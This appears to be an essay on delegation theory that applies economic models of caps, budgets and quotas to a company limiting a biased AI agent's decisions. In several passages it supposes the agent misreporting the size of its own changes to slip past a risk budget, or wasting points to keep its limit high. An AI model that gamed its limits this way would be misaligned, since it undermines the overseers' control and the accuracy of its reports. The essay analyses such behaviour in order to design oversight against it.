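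The choice of supplier fits the model least well, since suppliers don't lie on a scale, so the figures are only a rough guide. With v at 0.05, the company does better to keep the decision whatever the agent's bias is, because its plans for the next few years matter so much. Telling the agent those plans and letting it choose would cost only $5,000 at a bias of 0.1, but $45,000 at 0.3, slightly more than ignoring the agent and guessing. Since the company doesn't know the agent's bias here, it should keep the choice.

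### Trusting an agent with everything, or with some things

These comparisons assume that the principal knows which decision she is handing over. In *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment*, Herrmann, Qian and colleagues (2025) studied whether she would ever be right to trust a biased agent with whatever comes up. They considered how accurate the agent's beliefs are, how closely its goals match hers, and its reach, meaning the problems and options open to it.

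Dorst and colleagues showed in 2021 that a principal who shares the agent's goals prefers to delegate every possible decision exactly when she totally trusts the agent, meaning that whenever she learns it expects some quantity to be at least t, she comes to expect at least t too. If their goals differ, the condition is stricter. Suppose she learned exactly what the agent believes and wants. For every pair of actions, if she would then strictly prefer one, the agent must prefer it too. The agent must also never be more confident of one event than another when she, with that knowledge, would be more confident of the second.

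The proof shows why so little disagreement is enough. Suppose she and the agent would choose different actions in one situation. Herrmann and colleagues build a choice between two options whose results differ only in that situation. The agent picks the option she likes less, and in this choice its knowledge doesn't make up for that. She can't be willing to delegate every decision, since this choice is one of them.

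The server company could easily face such a choice. If software adjusts the number of servers to demand automatically, the company might have to choose between a setting that matches demand exactly and one that always keeps eight spare. An agent with a bias of ten servers prefers the setting with eight spare, but the principal knows without a forecast that she wants the exact one. Because the agent's information is useless to her here, even a tiny bias is a reason to make the decision herself. Choosing how many servers to rent by hand is different, because the agent's knowledge helps her far more there than its bias hurts her.

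Trusting an agent with a particular kind of decision is much easier to justify. In another of their examples, a ticket pays 1 if it rains, and the principal doesn't know in advance what price she will face. She thinks rain is 50% likely. The agent will say either 60% or 40%, and she believes it is far too cautious, because it always rains when the agent says 60% and never rains when the agent says 40%. If she lets the agent decide whether to buy, she is never worse off than if she decided without it, and she is better off at prices between 0.4 and 0.6. She still disagrees with its forecasts. If the price were 0.9 and she heard "60%", she would buy and the agent would not.

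For a limited kind of work, Alice can weigh each problem by how likely it is to come up, and delegate if the agent's mistakes would lose her less in total than her own. Either choice can turn out better. In one example, she can open a box that holds −5, 3 or 8 with equal probability. On her own, she would always open it, for an average of 2. Bob, the agent, first learns one value that the box doesn't hold. If he had her goals, he would use this to raise her average to 2.33. But he also gains 4 or loses 3 himself if the box is opened, and acting on that private stake lowers her average to 1.92. His knowledge would add 0.33 to her average, but his misalignment takes away 0.42, so she should decide for herself.

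The options an agent has access to can matter more than its beliefs and goals. In one example, Alice and Bob have the same beliefs and goals, but Alice can open only three boxes, while Bob can also open two better ones. Choosing sensibly, she averages 0.67 a box and he averages 1.9, so she would gain from hiring him even if he charged her 1 for each box. Greater access can also make delegation worse, because an agent with access to the live database has more harmful options than one that works on a copy. When a company gives an agent new permissions, it should therefore reassess which decisions to delegate, even if the agent itself hasn't changed.

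The framework compares delegating to the agent with deciding without it, and leaves out asking for its advice. In the rain example, advice would be better than either, because an agent with the same goals would report honestly and the principal could correct for the agent's caution. The scoring method also covers only single decisions to accept or reject a gamble. Herrmann and colleagues leave sequences of decisions for later work.

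They also suggest learning by trial when to delegate. In their preliminary simulations, a principal who repeatedly chose between acting and delegating, and kept track of the results, moved towards the better choice. They add that this works less well as the stakes rise. The company can find out by trial whether its agent repairs tests well, since a bad repair does little harm, but it can't do this for decisions about suppliers, where the stakes are higher.

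### What people and firms actually do

The best evidence on how a firm divides linked decisions comes from Dobrajska, Billinger and Karim (2015). *Delegation within Hierarchies* examines 761 interrelated decision tasks in one business process at a global Fortune 50 firm, which decentralised between 2008 and 2011 and redefined who could decide what. It distinguishes formal authority, the right to decide on paper, from real authority, held by whoever actually decides, and uses regressions to explain where each was held.

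Three things influenced whether managers delegated a task and how many levels down it went: how specialised the necessary knowledge was, how well it matched the managers' expertise, and how much information people had to process. These correspond loosely to the terms in the threshold. Knowledge and expertise determine how large an error each person would make, and the amount of information determines how burdensome it is to involve a manager. This evidence comes from one process in one firm, so the correspondence is only encouraging.

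Individuals seem to care about more than money when they choose whether to delegate. In *The Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights*, Bartling, Fehr and Herz (2014) measured how much people value making a decision apart from what it earns them. Each participant faced one gamble if she decided and another if she delegated, and the researchers found the certain sum she considered as good as each gamble. A participant who chose to decide even though that gamble was worth less to her was paying for control. On average, participants paid 17% of the money at stake, and the amount rose in proportion to the stakes.

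That last finding matters for the usual rule because a manager with this preference will be more inclined to keep larger decisions, even when they are otherwise the same as smaller ones. To others, her behaviour would look like prudence about high stakes.

Dessein and Holden (2021), in *Organizations with Power-Hungry Agents*, review several other experiments in which people paid for control. Fehr, Herz and Wilkening (2013) found that principals delegated much too little even where delegation was clearly the better choice. Owens, Grossman and Fackler (2014) found that the average participant gave up 8% to 15% of expected earnings to control their own payoff. The reason is less settled. Ferreira, Hanaki and Tarroux (2020), in *On the roots of the intrinsic value of decision rights*, tested independence from others, power and self-reliance as motives in France and Japan. Participants in both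 countries valued control, and only self-reliance explained it to a significant degree.

Dessein and Holden modelled how such preferences affect an organisation and found that managers hoard decisions most at the top. Their example is a university hiring a professor. The head of the division knows who is best but favours her own division, the dean above her is somewhat less partial, and the president is impartial. An uninformed dean can get an informed choice by passing the decision to the head. An uninformed president has less reason to delegate to the dean, who is often uninformed too and will pass the decision on to the head, whose choice may be far from what the president wants. So the president tends to keep the decision and make it badly. A director whose engineers hand their work on to an AI agent may similarly refuse to delegate to them because of what she thinks of the agent.

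In *Delegating in the Age of AI*, Ivanova-Stenzel and Tolksdorf (2025) report two laboratory experiments with real payments, one on hiring and one on forecasting. Participants stated separately how willing they were to delegate to an AI agent and to a human one. They delegated too little to both, even after learning that the agents performed better than they did, but they were more willing to delegate to the AI than to the human. Ivanova-Stenzel and Tolksdorf conclude that apparent distrust of algorithms may largely be a wish to decide for oneself.

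In *Trusting machines with morality*, Hüholt and Szech (2026) found the same preference for AI over a human delegate in a moral decision, across two experiments with 5,639 participants. Lenders in *Delegation to Humans and Algorithms in Financial Decision Making* (2026) were also more willing to delegate to an algorithm. But their borrowers repaid less often when the lender had delegated, and least often when an algorithm had made the decision. The borrowers attributed this to the lender's lack of effort and involvement. The threshold doesn't include this cost. If letting the agent act costs the company $1 of goodwill each time, the threshold in the first example drops from $500 to $375.

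Kaiser, Sunstein and Reisch (2025), however, presented ten scenarios, most of them involving serious risks, to representative samples in six countries in *On Preferring People to Algorithms*, and a strong majority in each country preferred a human decision-maker. This is compatible with the laboratory results, because the survey asked whether a human or an algorithm should make a decision, while laboratory participants gave up a decision of their own and may have been less comfortable giving it to another person.

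In *What to Delegate, What to Preserve*, 289 US adults each judged nine of 45 possible uses of an AI agent, one from each of nine areas of life. They were more willing to delegate communication and travel than health and professional work. Participants tended to want more automation if they trusted the agent, had experience using AI for the same task or expected savings, and less if they worried about losing personal fulfilment. Privacy concerns made no separate difference after accounting for the other factors. The paper also cites an audit by Shao and colleagues of 844 tasks in 104 US occupations. For nearly half the tasks, workers wanted more human involvement than experts considered technically necessary.

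Someone who enjoys planning her holidays has a good reason not to delegate them. But a manager who keeps a work decision because she enjoys making it does so at her employer's expense, often without noticing. The company can test for this by asking her what she would check that the agent hasn't, or what she knows that she can't tell it. If she has no answer to either question, her review won't reduce the agent's error, so it isn't worth her time however high the stakes are.

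## Limiting several delegated decisions with one budget

An agent that would always choose too much can still judge well which of two things needs more. Suppose a company runs two websites. Each needs between 0 and 100 servers next month, and the two demands are independent. The agent has both forecasts and would rent 50 servers too many for each site. Its total would be 100 servers too high, but the difference between its two figures would be right because the equal errors cancel. If site A needs 70 servers and site B needs 20, the agent would rent 120 and 70, still a difference of 50.

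The principal can use this by limiting the total and leaving the split to the agent. If she allows 100 servers in all, the agent must rent 90 fewer than the 190 it would choose. With squared losses, it does best to spread the shortfall evenly, so it rents 75 for A and 25 for B, each only five away from what she would have chosen. Separate caps do much worse here, because at a bias of 50 servers the best cap on each site is so tight that the agent rents 50 for each site every month, which is what she would have guessed without the agent.

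Economists call a limit on the sum or weighted sum of several actions a budget. The budget can be in servers, money, hours or risk.

### When separate caps leave no choice

Kleiner works through this problem on a scale from 0 to 1, with independent, evenly spread states and the same bias b on both decisions. Once b reaches 1/2, separate caps leave the agent no choice, so the principal loses 1/12 on each decision, or 1/6 in total, the same as she would without the agent.

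Now let her fix the total at y₁ + y₂ = 1, which is the total she would choose on average. The agent minimises (y₁ − θ₁ − b)² + (y₂ − θ₂ − b)² with y₂ = 1 − y₁, and the answer is

y₁ = 1/2 + (θ₁ − θ₂)/2 and y₂ = 1/2 − (θ₁ − θ₂)/2.

The bias cancels out, so her error is (1 − θ₁ − θ₂)/2 on both decisions and her loss in any given state is (1 − θ₁ − θ₂)²/2. Because θ₁ + θ₂ averages 1, the expected value of (1 − θ₁ − θ₂)² is the variance of the sum, 1/12 + 1/12 = 1/6. Her expected loss is half of this, or 1/12.

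The budget therefore halves her loss, whether the agent would rent 50 servers too many or 5,000. The remaining loss comes from not knowing the total, since she never learns whether both sites are busy. Her typical error on each site is about 20 servers, compared with 29 if she guesses.

Kleiner proves that no other rule does better at these biases, even one that uses lotteries. The result also holds for other distributions, provided the two states are independent draws from the same symmetric, log-concave distribution (a family that includes a bell curve cut off at both ends) and the bias is at least half the range. The agent uses the whole budget without being forced to. At b = 1/2 or more, the total it wants is never below 1, so a ceiling of 1 has the same effect as a fixed sum of 1.

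### Smaller biases and the curved limit

When the agent is only mildly biased, fixing the total wastes the agent's knowledge of that total. At b = 1/4, the best separate caps are at 3/4. The loss is then b² − 4b³/3 = 1/16 − 1/48 = 1/24 per decision, or 1/12 for the pair, which equals the loss from fixing the total.

The two rules do badly in different months, though. If site A needs 100 servers and site B needs none, the agent rents 75 and 25 under separate caps, but 100 and 0 under the fixed total. If both sites need 95, it rents 75 for each under separate caps and only 50 for each under the fixed total. The fixed total is also worse when both sites need only 10, because it makes the agent rent 50 for each, while under separate caps it would rent 35.

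One fix is to let the agent use less than the total. As with the best cap on one decision, the best ceiling equals the total she would choose on average in the states where the ceiling binds. At b = 1/4 this is about 1.15, or 115 servers, and her loss falls to 0.064.

| Rule for the two decisions | Loss at b = 0.1 | Loss at b = 0.25 | Loss at b = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No limit | 0.020 | 0.125 | 0.500 |
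| Separate caps, best level | 0.017 | 0.083 | 0.167 |
| Total fixed at 1 | 0.083 | 0.083 | 0.083 |
| Ceiling on the total, best level | 0.018 | 0.064 | 0.083 |

The ceiling on the total does better than separate caps when the bias is above about 0.15. Below that, separate caps are only slightly better.

A fixed ceiling on the total is still not the best rule at b = 1/4, because the right ceiling depends on how much the two sites' needs differ. If they need the same number of servers, their total can range from 0 to 200, and a ceiling of 115 is too strict. If their needs differ by 80, the total must be between 80 and 120 and averages 100, so 115 is too generous. A principal who could see the difference would set the ceiling at 150 minus the difference or at 100, whichever is higher.

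She sees only what the agent rents, so her rule can depend only on the rentals. If she capped their total at 150 minus the difference between them, this would amount to capping the larger rental at 75, and the agent would narrow the gap between the sites to be allowed a larger total. She therefore has to compromise between a fixed ceiling on the total, which never distorts the split, and separate caps, which distort it but control lopsided months better.

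Kleiner's optimal limit is a compromise of this sort. When the two rentals are equal, the agent can trade them one for one. As the rentals move apart, the agent must give up more than one server at the quieter site to add one at the busier site, and at the far end the rate returns to one for one. The boundary is therefore curved, and it bends inwards in places, so the midpoint of two permitted combinations may be forbidden. Kleiner proves that every optimal set has this property when the bias is between 0 and 1/2.

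At b = 1/4, however, the curved limit reduces the principal's loss by only 11% at most compared with the plain ceiling. She would lose 0.057 even if she could see the difference, and no rule can do better when she can't. A company that has to explain its rules to engineers and enforce them in software would do well to use the plain ceiling.

### Why many decisions make the loss per decision vanish

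The same calculation works for n independent decisions when the principal fixes their total at n/2. The agent spreads its shortfall evenly, so her error on every decision is the gap between 1/2 and the average of the n states. Her loss per decision is the variance of that average, 1/(12n), which is 0.042 with two decisions, 0.0083 with ten and 0.00083 with a hundred. Her total loss is 1/12 for any n. The loss per decision falls because the average state is the only thing she doesn't learn, and it becomes more predictable as unrelated highs and lows offset each other.

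At a bias of 0.1, separate caps lose 0.0087 per decision, so even a crude fixed total is better from the tenth decision onwards.

*Delegating Multiple Decisions* (Frankel, 2016) develops this idea as capping an agent against its bias. In general, such a cap limits how much more the agent gains than the principal does from the chosen actions. Suppose the principal's ideal action is θ and the agent's is θ + b. With squared losses, the gap for an action y is (y − θ)² − (y − θ − b)² = 2b(y − θ) − b². Only 2b·y depends on the action, so limiting the gap over all decisions means limiting a weighted sum of the actions, or equivalently their weighted average, with weights proportional to the biases. If the biases are equal, this is a ceiling on the total.

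Frankel found that this ceiling can be exactly optimal when the agent's biases are constant across states. The proof covers squared losses and independent states with the same normal (bell-curve) distribution. The distribution matters because, in Kleiner's analysis, a single budget is best only if the principal would set the same ceiling after learning the differences between the states. With independent normal states of equal variance, the differences carry no information about the total, so she would keep the same ceiling. With the evenly spread states of the two websites, a big difference rules out very high and very low totals, so she wants the ceiling to curve.

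For other distributions, Frankel's result is approximate. If the variances of the states stay below some common bound, then as the number of independent decisions grows, a suitable ceiling brings the principal's payoff per decision close to what she would get if she knew every state.

The idea of linking unrelated decisions goes back to *Overcoming Incentive Constraints by Linking Decisions*, which Matthew Jackson and Hugo Sonnenschein published in 2007. They considered many independent copies of the same decision, each based on what people report about their preferences. People who can report anything may exaggerate every time, so Jackson and Sonnenschein require each person's reports to match the frequencies the designer expects. If three cases in ten are urgent on average, a person may label only three in ten as urgent, and does best to use those labels on the cases that really are urgent.

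When there are few cases, the quota itself causes errors. If half of all cases are urgent on average, a quota of one half forces wrong labels on 25% of cases when there are two, 12% when there are ten and 4% when there are a hundred.

*Comment on Jackson and Sonnenschein (2007) "Overcoming Incentive Constraints by Linking Decisions"* (Ball, Jackson and Kattwinkel, 2022) corrects one step of the original argument with an example. An agent sees three equally common types of case, A, B and C, and must report each type exactly once over three cases. If the true types are A, A and B, the agent could meet the quota with one lie, by calling one of the A cases C. But if treating an A case as C is very harmful, the agent prefers to call that case B and the real B case C, which takes two lies. Nobody in this example disagrees about the right choices, so every error comes from the quota. The paper shows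 that the number of lies is at most the minimum the quota forces, multiplied by one less than the number of types. The share of lies therefore still approaches zero as the number of cases grows, and the main theorem still holds.

Quotas also depend on the designer's forecast. Ball and Kattwinkel (2023), in *Quota Mechanisms*, derived a guarantee on decision errors for a finite number of linked decisions, which no rule without payments can improve on, and measured how sensitive quotas are to a wrong estimate of the frequencies. In the server example, if the principal fixes the total at m per decision when the average need is 1/2, she loses (m − 1/2)² + 1/(12n) per decision. More decisions shrink only the second term, so a forecast that is wrong by 0.1 adds 0.01 to her loss per decision, however many decisions she links. She would lose the same amount by giving full discretion to an agent with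 a bias of 0.1. A budget replaces the loss from the agent's bias with the loss from her own forecast error, so it helps only if she knows the average need fairly well.

### Caps on single items inside a shared limit

In these models the agent could always spend more if nobody stopped it. Often, though, the resource is finite and the conflict is about how much to leave for other uses. *Delegating Resource Allocation* (Galperti, 2015) studies a government that divides a country's income between private consumption and several public services. The government favours public spending as a whole more than society does, but the two agree on how to divide any given amount among the services. A company that splits engineering hours between new features and maintenance is in a similar position if its agent overrates maintenance but judges well which maintenance matters.

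The natural remedy is a cap on total public spending, and Galperti shows that such a cap beats full discretion if it binds in some states. A cap on a single service also beats full discretion, even though society and the government agree about the services. This cap distorts the split among services by pushing some of the money it frees into the others, but the first unit of distortion does almost no harm because the split was already about right. The rest of the freed money goes to private consumption, which the government always undervalues, so the first unit moved there brings a clear gain.

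Whether to combine a limit on total spending with caps on individual services depends on how strong the government's bias is. When the bias is weak, the best policy needs both. Society then sets the total limit so high that it binds only when every service is valuable at once, so the government can still overspend in a year when just one service is valuable. A cap on each service limits that overspending. When the bias is strong, the total limit binds anyway, and extra caps only distort how the money is divided. If the bias is strong enough, society does best to fix total spending and let the government divide it freely, much as in Kleiner's example.

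A long list of rules is therefore poor evidence that the principal distrusts the agent. Galperti compares only caps and floors, so some more complicated rule could do better. But the pattern agrees with the table for the two websites, where limits on single items are useful when the bias is small and a limit on the total provides most of the benefit when it is large.

### A monthly limit for the maintenance agent

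These economists were writing about managers, tariffs and public spending, so a budget for an AI agent extends their reasoning and still needs testing. The booking company's agent looks like a suitable candidate because its biases on library updates and refactoring are in the same direction.

The company could give the agent a monthly risk limit and let it choose which changes to make within that limit. The company would first assign risk points to each kind of change, for example one point for a small library update, five for a large one and one for every hundred lines of rewritten code. Suppose the engineers review the past year and conclude that the worthwhile work averaged 80 points a month, while the agent proposed about 120. The company would then set the limit at 80.

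In the first month, several libraries publish security fixes, and the company would ideally spend 50 points on updates and 20 on refactoring. The agent wants 20 more on each, 70 and 40, so it has to cut 30 points to fit the 80-point budget. It cuts 15 from each and ends at 55 and 25. In the second month, few updates come out but one part of the code has become hard to work on, so the ideal is 25 on updates and 65 on refactoring. The agent wants 45 and 85, and cuts that to 20 and 60. All four figures are within five points of the ideal, and nobody had to ask the agent which kind of work mattered more or check its answer. If the company had instead capped each kind of work at 40, the agent would have spent 40 on each in both months, missing the ideal by 10 to 25 points each time.

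The company, or software it controls, has to count the points, because an agent that assigns points to its own changes can get around the limit by calling a large change a small one. The points listed for each change should also match the harm it could do as closely as possible. If the list counts changes and ignores their size, the agent can do more within the same budget by making each change larger.

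Some work should stay outside the budget. If test repairs counted towards the limit, the agent would do fewer of them to save points for rewriting, and the company wants those repairs done properly. More generally, a budget discourages all the work it covers, so it suits only decisions on which the agent tends to do too much, and by similar amounts. If the amounts differ, the decisions need different weights.

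Galperti's result suggests adding a separate cap on refactoring. If the agent is only slightly too eager, the company will set a generous total limit, perhaps 110 points. In a month with few updates, the agent could use nearly all of it for refactoring. A cap of 70 points on refactoring would prevent this without affecting ordinary months.

The company also has to keep to the 80-point limit in busy months, when both sides will want more. If it agrees whenever the agent asks, the agent will ask every month. Next month's limit should not depend on how much the agent spent this month, since an agent that expects a lower limit after leaving points unused has a reason to waste them.

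### Where the limit breaks down

A month may contain too few decisions for good and bad luck to even out. A quarterly limit would cover three times as many, but the agent would have to commit points in the first week without knowing which decisions will come up in the tenth. In the models of Kleiner and of Jackson and Sonnenschein, the agent knows every state before it divides anything. If the agent in the two-website example has to settle site A before it sees the forecast for B, its best choice with the total fixed at 1 is y₁ = θ₁/2 + 1/4, and the principal's loss is 1/8. The bias still cancels, but the principal gets only half of the gain over separate caps, since the loss is 1/6 with separate caps and 1/12 with a budget when the agent knows both forecasts.

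Correlation does more damage. If the two states have correlation ρ, the fixed total loses (1 + ρ)/12. At ρ = 1 that is 1/6, no better than guessing, because the sites are always equally busy and the agent gains nothing by shifting part of the total between them. Adding decisions doesn't eliminate the loss, which approaches ρ/12 per decision. At a bias of 0.1, a correlation above 0.12 makes the fixed total worse than no limit, however many decisions it covers. A security flaw in a component that many libraries share has this effect, because dozens of updates become urgent in the same week and the limit binds just when the company would want to lift it. The company can partly fix this by tying the limit to something it can observe itself, such as by adding points for every published security warning that affects its software.

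*Prior-Free Delegation* (McGovern, Napp and Zheng, 2026) studies a principal who knows the agent's preferences but not how the states are distributed, and who wants the best worst-case guarantee. When each side's preferences have the same form on every decision, she gets that guarantee by handling each decision separately, and linking them doesn't improve it. This is because the states are perfectly correlated in the worst case. A single draw determines all of them, so the principal in effect faces one decision repeated many times.

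In the server example, if each site needs 100 servers and the total is fixed at 100, each site is 50 short and the loss per decision is 0.25. With a separate cap of 1 − b on each decision and a bias of b = 0.1, the loss per decision never exceeds 0.01. The rule that McGovern and colleagues recommend uses lotteries, but at this bias its guarantee is almost the same as the cap's. The worst case is too pessimistic a standard for a company with a year of records. It is more suitable for the first months on a new system, when nobody knows what an average month looks like, so separate caps are the safer start.

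A plain limit on the total no longer cancels the agent's bias when the stakes are unequal. Suppose errors on site A matter nine times as much as errors on site B, to both the principal and the agent, and the bias is 1/2. The agent then makes most of its cuts on site B, where errors matter less. On average it rents 40 servers too many for A and 40 too few for B. The principal's weighted loss is 1.75, about twice the 0.83 she would lose by guessing both numbers. Weighting the budget by the stakes, so that a server for A uses up nine times as much of it, makes the bias cancel again. But the loss falls only to 0.68, which is 18% less than from guessing, compared with 50% less when the stakes are equal.

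The saving is small because one decision dominates. If the decisions have weights k, a budget over them works about as well as one over (sum of k)² / (sum of k²) equal decisions. This equivalent number is 1.2 for the two websites. It is 1.4 for forty library updates with $100 at stake in each and one database migration with $20,000 at stake. The migration therefore belongs outside the budget, where an engineer can review it separately. Without it, the updates count as forty equal decisions.

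## Allowing for biases that differ between decisions or are unknown

A single budget corrected the booking company's agent because the agent wanted too much of everything by the same amount, 20 points on library updates and 20 on refactoring. Other agents may be less even, and the company may not know their biases at all. The right limit depends on what it knows:

- If it knows that the biases are equal, a plain limit on the total is enough.
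- If it knows that they differ, the limit should press harder on the decision with the larger bias, or tie the decisions to each other.
- If it doesn't know them, it can still fix a total or a number of approvals, provided the agent leans equally far on everything the limit covers.

### Weights that follow the bias

Suppose the worthwhile work averages 40 points on updates and 40 on refactoring, but the agent would choose 50 and 70. If the only restriction is a limit of 80 on the total, the agent has to cut 40 points. It takes 20 from each, leaving 30 for updates and 50 for refactoring. The total is right, but every month the agent spends 10 points too few on updates and 10 too many on refactoring.

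The company can correct this by making refactoring use up the budget three times as fast, because the agent's bias there is three times as large. An average worthwhile month then costs 40 + 3 × 40 = 160 points, so 160 becomes the limit. The agent's own plan would cost 50 + 3 × 70 = 260. Each unit of refactoring it gives up now saves three times as much, so it cuts refactoring by 30 and updates by 10, and ends at 40 and 40. This is the weighting from Frankel's *Delegating Multiple Decisions*. (If the stakes differ too, the weight on each decision is its stake times its bias.)

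For the two websites with independent demand, the principal loses 1/12 (0.083) under a fixed total weighted in this way, whatever the two biases are. An unweighted total adds half the square of the difference between the biases to that loss. With biases of 0.5 and 1, the principal then loses 0.208, more than the 0.167 from guessing both numbers.

A decision on which the agent's preferences match the principal's gets a weight of zero, so the agent makes it freely. If the biases point in opposite directions, one weight is negative. Suppose an agent rents too many servers for one of two sites and, by the same margin, too few for the other. The principal should then fix the difference between the two numbers and let the agent choose how high both should be.

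### When the same facts govern both decisions

A budget works by letting busy and quiet decisions offset each other. If one demand forecast determines both how many servers to rent and how many support staff to hire, both decisions are busy at the same time and can't offset each other. Koessler and Martimort (2012) studied this case in *Optimal delegation with multi-dimensional decisions*. Their agent observes a single state, and the principal, who knows the agent's bias on each of two actions, limits both. Linking the actions can help her more than an ordinary cap does, but only if the two biases differ.

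Suppose servers and staff are both measured on a scale from 0 to 100, and the right number is the same for both. The agent would rent 10 too many servers and hire 30 too many people. Separate caps of 90 servers and 70 staff reduce the principal's loss from 0.100 to 0.063.

Linking the two decisions does slightly better. The principal requires the two numbers to be equal and lets the agent choose the common number, up to 80. The agent compromises between its two biases and goes 20 too high on both. Because losses grow with the square of the error, two medium errors produce a smaller total loss than a small one and a large one, so her loss falls to 0.059.

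The best rule lets the gap between the two numbers vary. Koessler and Martimort (2008), in *Multidimensional Communication Mechanisms*, an earlier version of the paper, derive the equations for it. (Their agent wants too little instead of too much, which only turns the scale round.) Solving them for these biases gives a menu of permitted pairs, including these four:

| Right number of each | Agent wants (servers, staff) | Agent picks (servers, staff) |
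|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10, 30 | 9, 27 |
| 31 | 41, 61 | 50, 50 |
| 70 | 80, 100 | 85, 73 |
| 100 | 110, 130 | 91, 73 |

The agent always wants 20 more staff than servers. The menu gives it 18 more at the low end, equal numbers in the middle, and 18 fewer at the high end. A larger total therefore comes with a gap the agent likes less, which discourages it from exaggerating demand. The principal wants equal numbers, so she loses nothing from this in the middle of the menu. At the ends she accepts a gap to learn more about demand. Her loss is 0.053.

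Koessler and Martimort show in general that the agent never gets its ideal pair, and that the pair it does get changes with every change in the state. A cap, by contrast, gives the same answer in all the states where it binds. The published version adds that delegation is always strictly valuable when the biases differ, even if separate caps would leave the agent no choice. But the gain can be small, and with biases of 0.6 and 0.8, the best menu lowers the loss only from 0.167 to 0.162.

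I doubt anyone would run the full menu. The company would have to know both biases precisely and explain to its staff why renting more servers can mean hiring fewer people. To use the rule of equal numbers, it needs only the right ratio between the two and a rough idea of the average bias. Koessler and Martimort prove that the rule's disadvantage compared with the menu shrinks at least as fast as the square of the difference between the biases. In the example, the rule loses 11% more than the menu.

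However, separate caps do better than the equal-numbers rule once the average bias exceeds 0.25. At biases of 0.2 and 0.4, for example, the total loss is 0.104 with separate caps and 0.108 with the equal-numbers rule. Linking the decisions also requires one principal in charge of both, since two managers with one decision each would go back to separate caps.

### Putting risk into a decision both sides agree on

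If the agent is biased on one decision and aligned on another, the weighted budget does not restrict the aligned one. Kleiner shows that the principal can sometimes do better by making the aligned decision risky. If the principal cares little about that decision and the agent cares a lot, the risk can discipline the agent on the decision where it is biased.

Suppose a manager would rent ten servers too many. She also decides when her team starts work, and the company would be happy with her choice. She cares equally about both decisions, but the company cares only a hundredth as much about the start time as about the servers. The company announces that it will follow her preferred start time with a random error whose variance is 2by, where y is the number of servers she rents, measured on the scale from 0 to 1.

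Her expected loss is then (y − θ − b)² + 2b·y, which is smallest at y = θ, so she rents the right number in every state. The variance averages b, or 0.1, so the company loses 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.001, compared with 0.0087 under the best cap. The error has to be random because she would cancel a predictable one by asking for an earlier or later start.

It is hard to imagine a company doing this. At 50 servers, the error would typically be about a third of the range of sensible start times. Once the manager has rented the servers, the lottery helps nobody, so both sides would want to call it off. If she expects that, the lottery has no effect on her. The company must also know how much she cares about the start time. If she cares half as much as it assumed, half of her bias remains, and if she cares three times as much, she rents 20 servers too few. With an AI agent, the company would first have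 to find an aligned decision that the agent weighs as heavily as the one it is biased on, and the company has no obvious way to check that.

The principle may work without the lottery if larger choices carry a drawback that matters more to the agent than to the company. If the booking company's agent learned in training to finish quickly, requiring longer test runs for bigger changes might lead it to propose fewer big changes, and the extra tests are useful anyway. The company could try this on a sample of tasks before relying on it.

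### Fixing the number when the bias is unknown

Suppose the company replaces the model behind its agent and has no record of how the new one behaves. But its years of records on the work show that about three in ten change requests deserve a fast track, so it gives the agent requests in batches of ten and tells it to fast-track exactly three.

An agent that favours releases in general would like to fast-track all ten requests, and a timid one would like to fast-track none. Both still pick the three best, because adding the same amount to the value of every request doesn't change their order.

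Frankel (2014), in *Aligned Delegation*, builds a general theory on this idea. His principal knows how the states are distributed but knows only that the agent's preferences belong to some set. She looks for the rule that does best against the worst agent in that set. In the rules he finds, every agent in the set behaves as though it had the principal's preferences, which is what the title means. How strict the rule has to be depends on how much she can rule out about the agent:

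- If the agent's bias is some unknown constant, she fixes the sum of the actions. Frankel's example is a teacher who may give any grades as long as the class average is 3.0.
- If the agent may also lean towards moderate or extreme actions, she fixes the sum of the squares too. Otherwise a teacher who gives every student a B meets the average and conveys nothing.
- If she knows only that the agent, like her, wants higher actions in higher states, she asks it to rank the cases and attaches a fixed action to each rank, as in a strict grading curve.

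When the agent's bias is unknown, the sum has to be exact. A ceiling would not correct an agent biased toward choosing too little, so the agent has to use the full amount even in a quiet month.

Frankel's proof shows why, when the set of possible agents is large enough, the principal gains nothing in the worst case from a cleverer rule that leaves the agent more freedom. The set then includes agents so extreme that they care first about the average action, then about the spread, and consider the facts only to break ties. If a rule lets such an agent influence how many high and low actions it takes, the agent uses that influence in the same way whatever the facts are. The principal may as well fix the list of actions herself and let the agent match them to cases.

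With ten websites and evenly spread demand, the best ranking rule gives the busiest site 91 servers, the next 82, and so on down to 9. The principal's loss is 1/66, or 0.015, per site, so she gets 82% of what she would gain from knowing every state. If she could be sure that the bias was constant, she would not need the ranking rule's protection and could fix the total number of servers instead, which would reduce her loss to 0.008 per site.

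The agent also has to see all the cases before it ranks them. When cases arrive one at a time, Frankel gives the agent a list of actions to use up, but agreement on the ranking is no longer enough. In one of his examples, the agent has one approval to use across two decisions, and a middling case comes first. The principal would save the approval, since she thinks an average future case is better than this one, but the agent would use it. They rank known cases identically but disagree about how a middling case compares with an uncertain one. With squared losses they can't disagree in this way, because both judge an uncertain case by its expected state. Collecting change requests into batches avoids the problem.

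### When the agent favours one kind of request

Frankel's agent has the same preferences on every decision. Suppose instead that the agent favors new features over bug fixes. A batch contains five fixes worth 9, 7, 6, 4 and 2 points and five features worth 8, 5, 3, 2 and 1. With a quota of three, the best choice is the items worth 9, 8 and 7. If the agent adds three points to the value of every feature, it still meets the quota but picks the items worth 9, 8 and 5.

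The company could set a quota for each kind, such as two fixes and one feature. Within each kind, the agent's preference is again the same for every request, so it picks 9, 7 and 8. But the company has to know how many of each kind deserve the fast track, and a fixed quota is less accurate for small groups.

A fixed total has the same weakness. It removes the average of the agent's biases but not their variance across decisions, so with n independent decisions from the benchmark, the loss per decision is that variance plus 1/(12n). An agent that would rent 50 servers too many in every decision therefore adds no loss. An agent that is right on average, but 20 too high on half of the decisions and 20 too low on the other half, adds 0.04 per decision, as much as a bias of 20 with no limit. A principal who fixes a total needs to know how much the biases differ between decisions, much more than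 how large they are.

### Why some recent results favour simpler rules

Three results from 2026 seem to point away from rankings and budgets. In one, McGovern and colleagues find that separate rules give the best guarantee. Unlike Frankel's principal, theirs doesn't know the distribution of the states, so she can't tell what a total or quota should be.

McGovern and colleagues' result still holds when the biases differ between decisions in some ways. For example, the agent may be biased upwards on one decision and downwards on another. But if the biases are constant and the principal's best action equals the state on every decision, the biases must be the same size. Koessler and Martimort's example breaks this condition, and linking helps there even though both decisions depend on a single state, as they do in McGovern and colleagues' worst case. McGovern and colleagues accept that linking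 might improve the guarantee when their condition fails.

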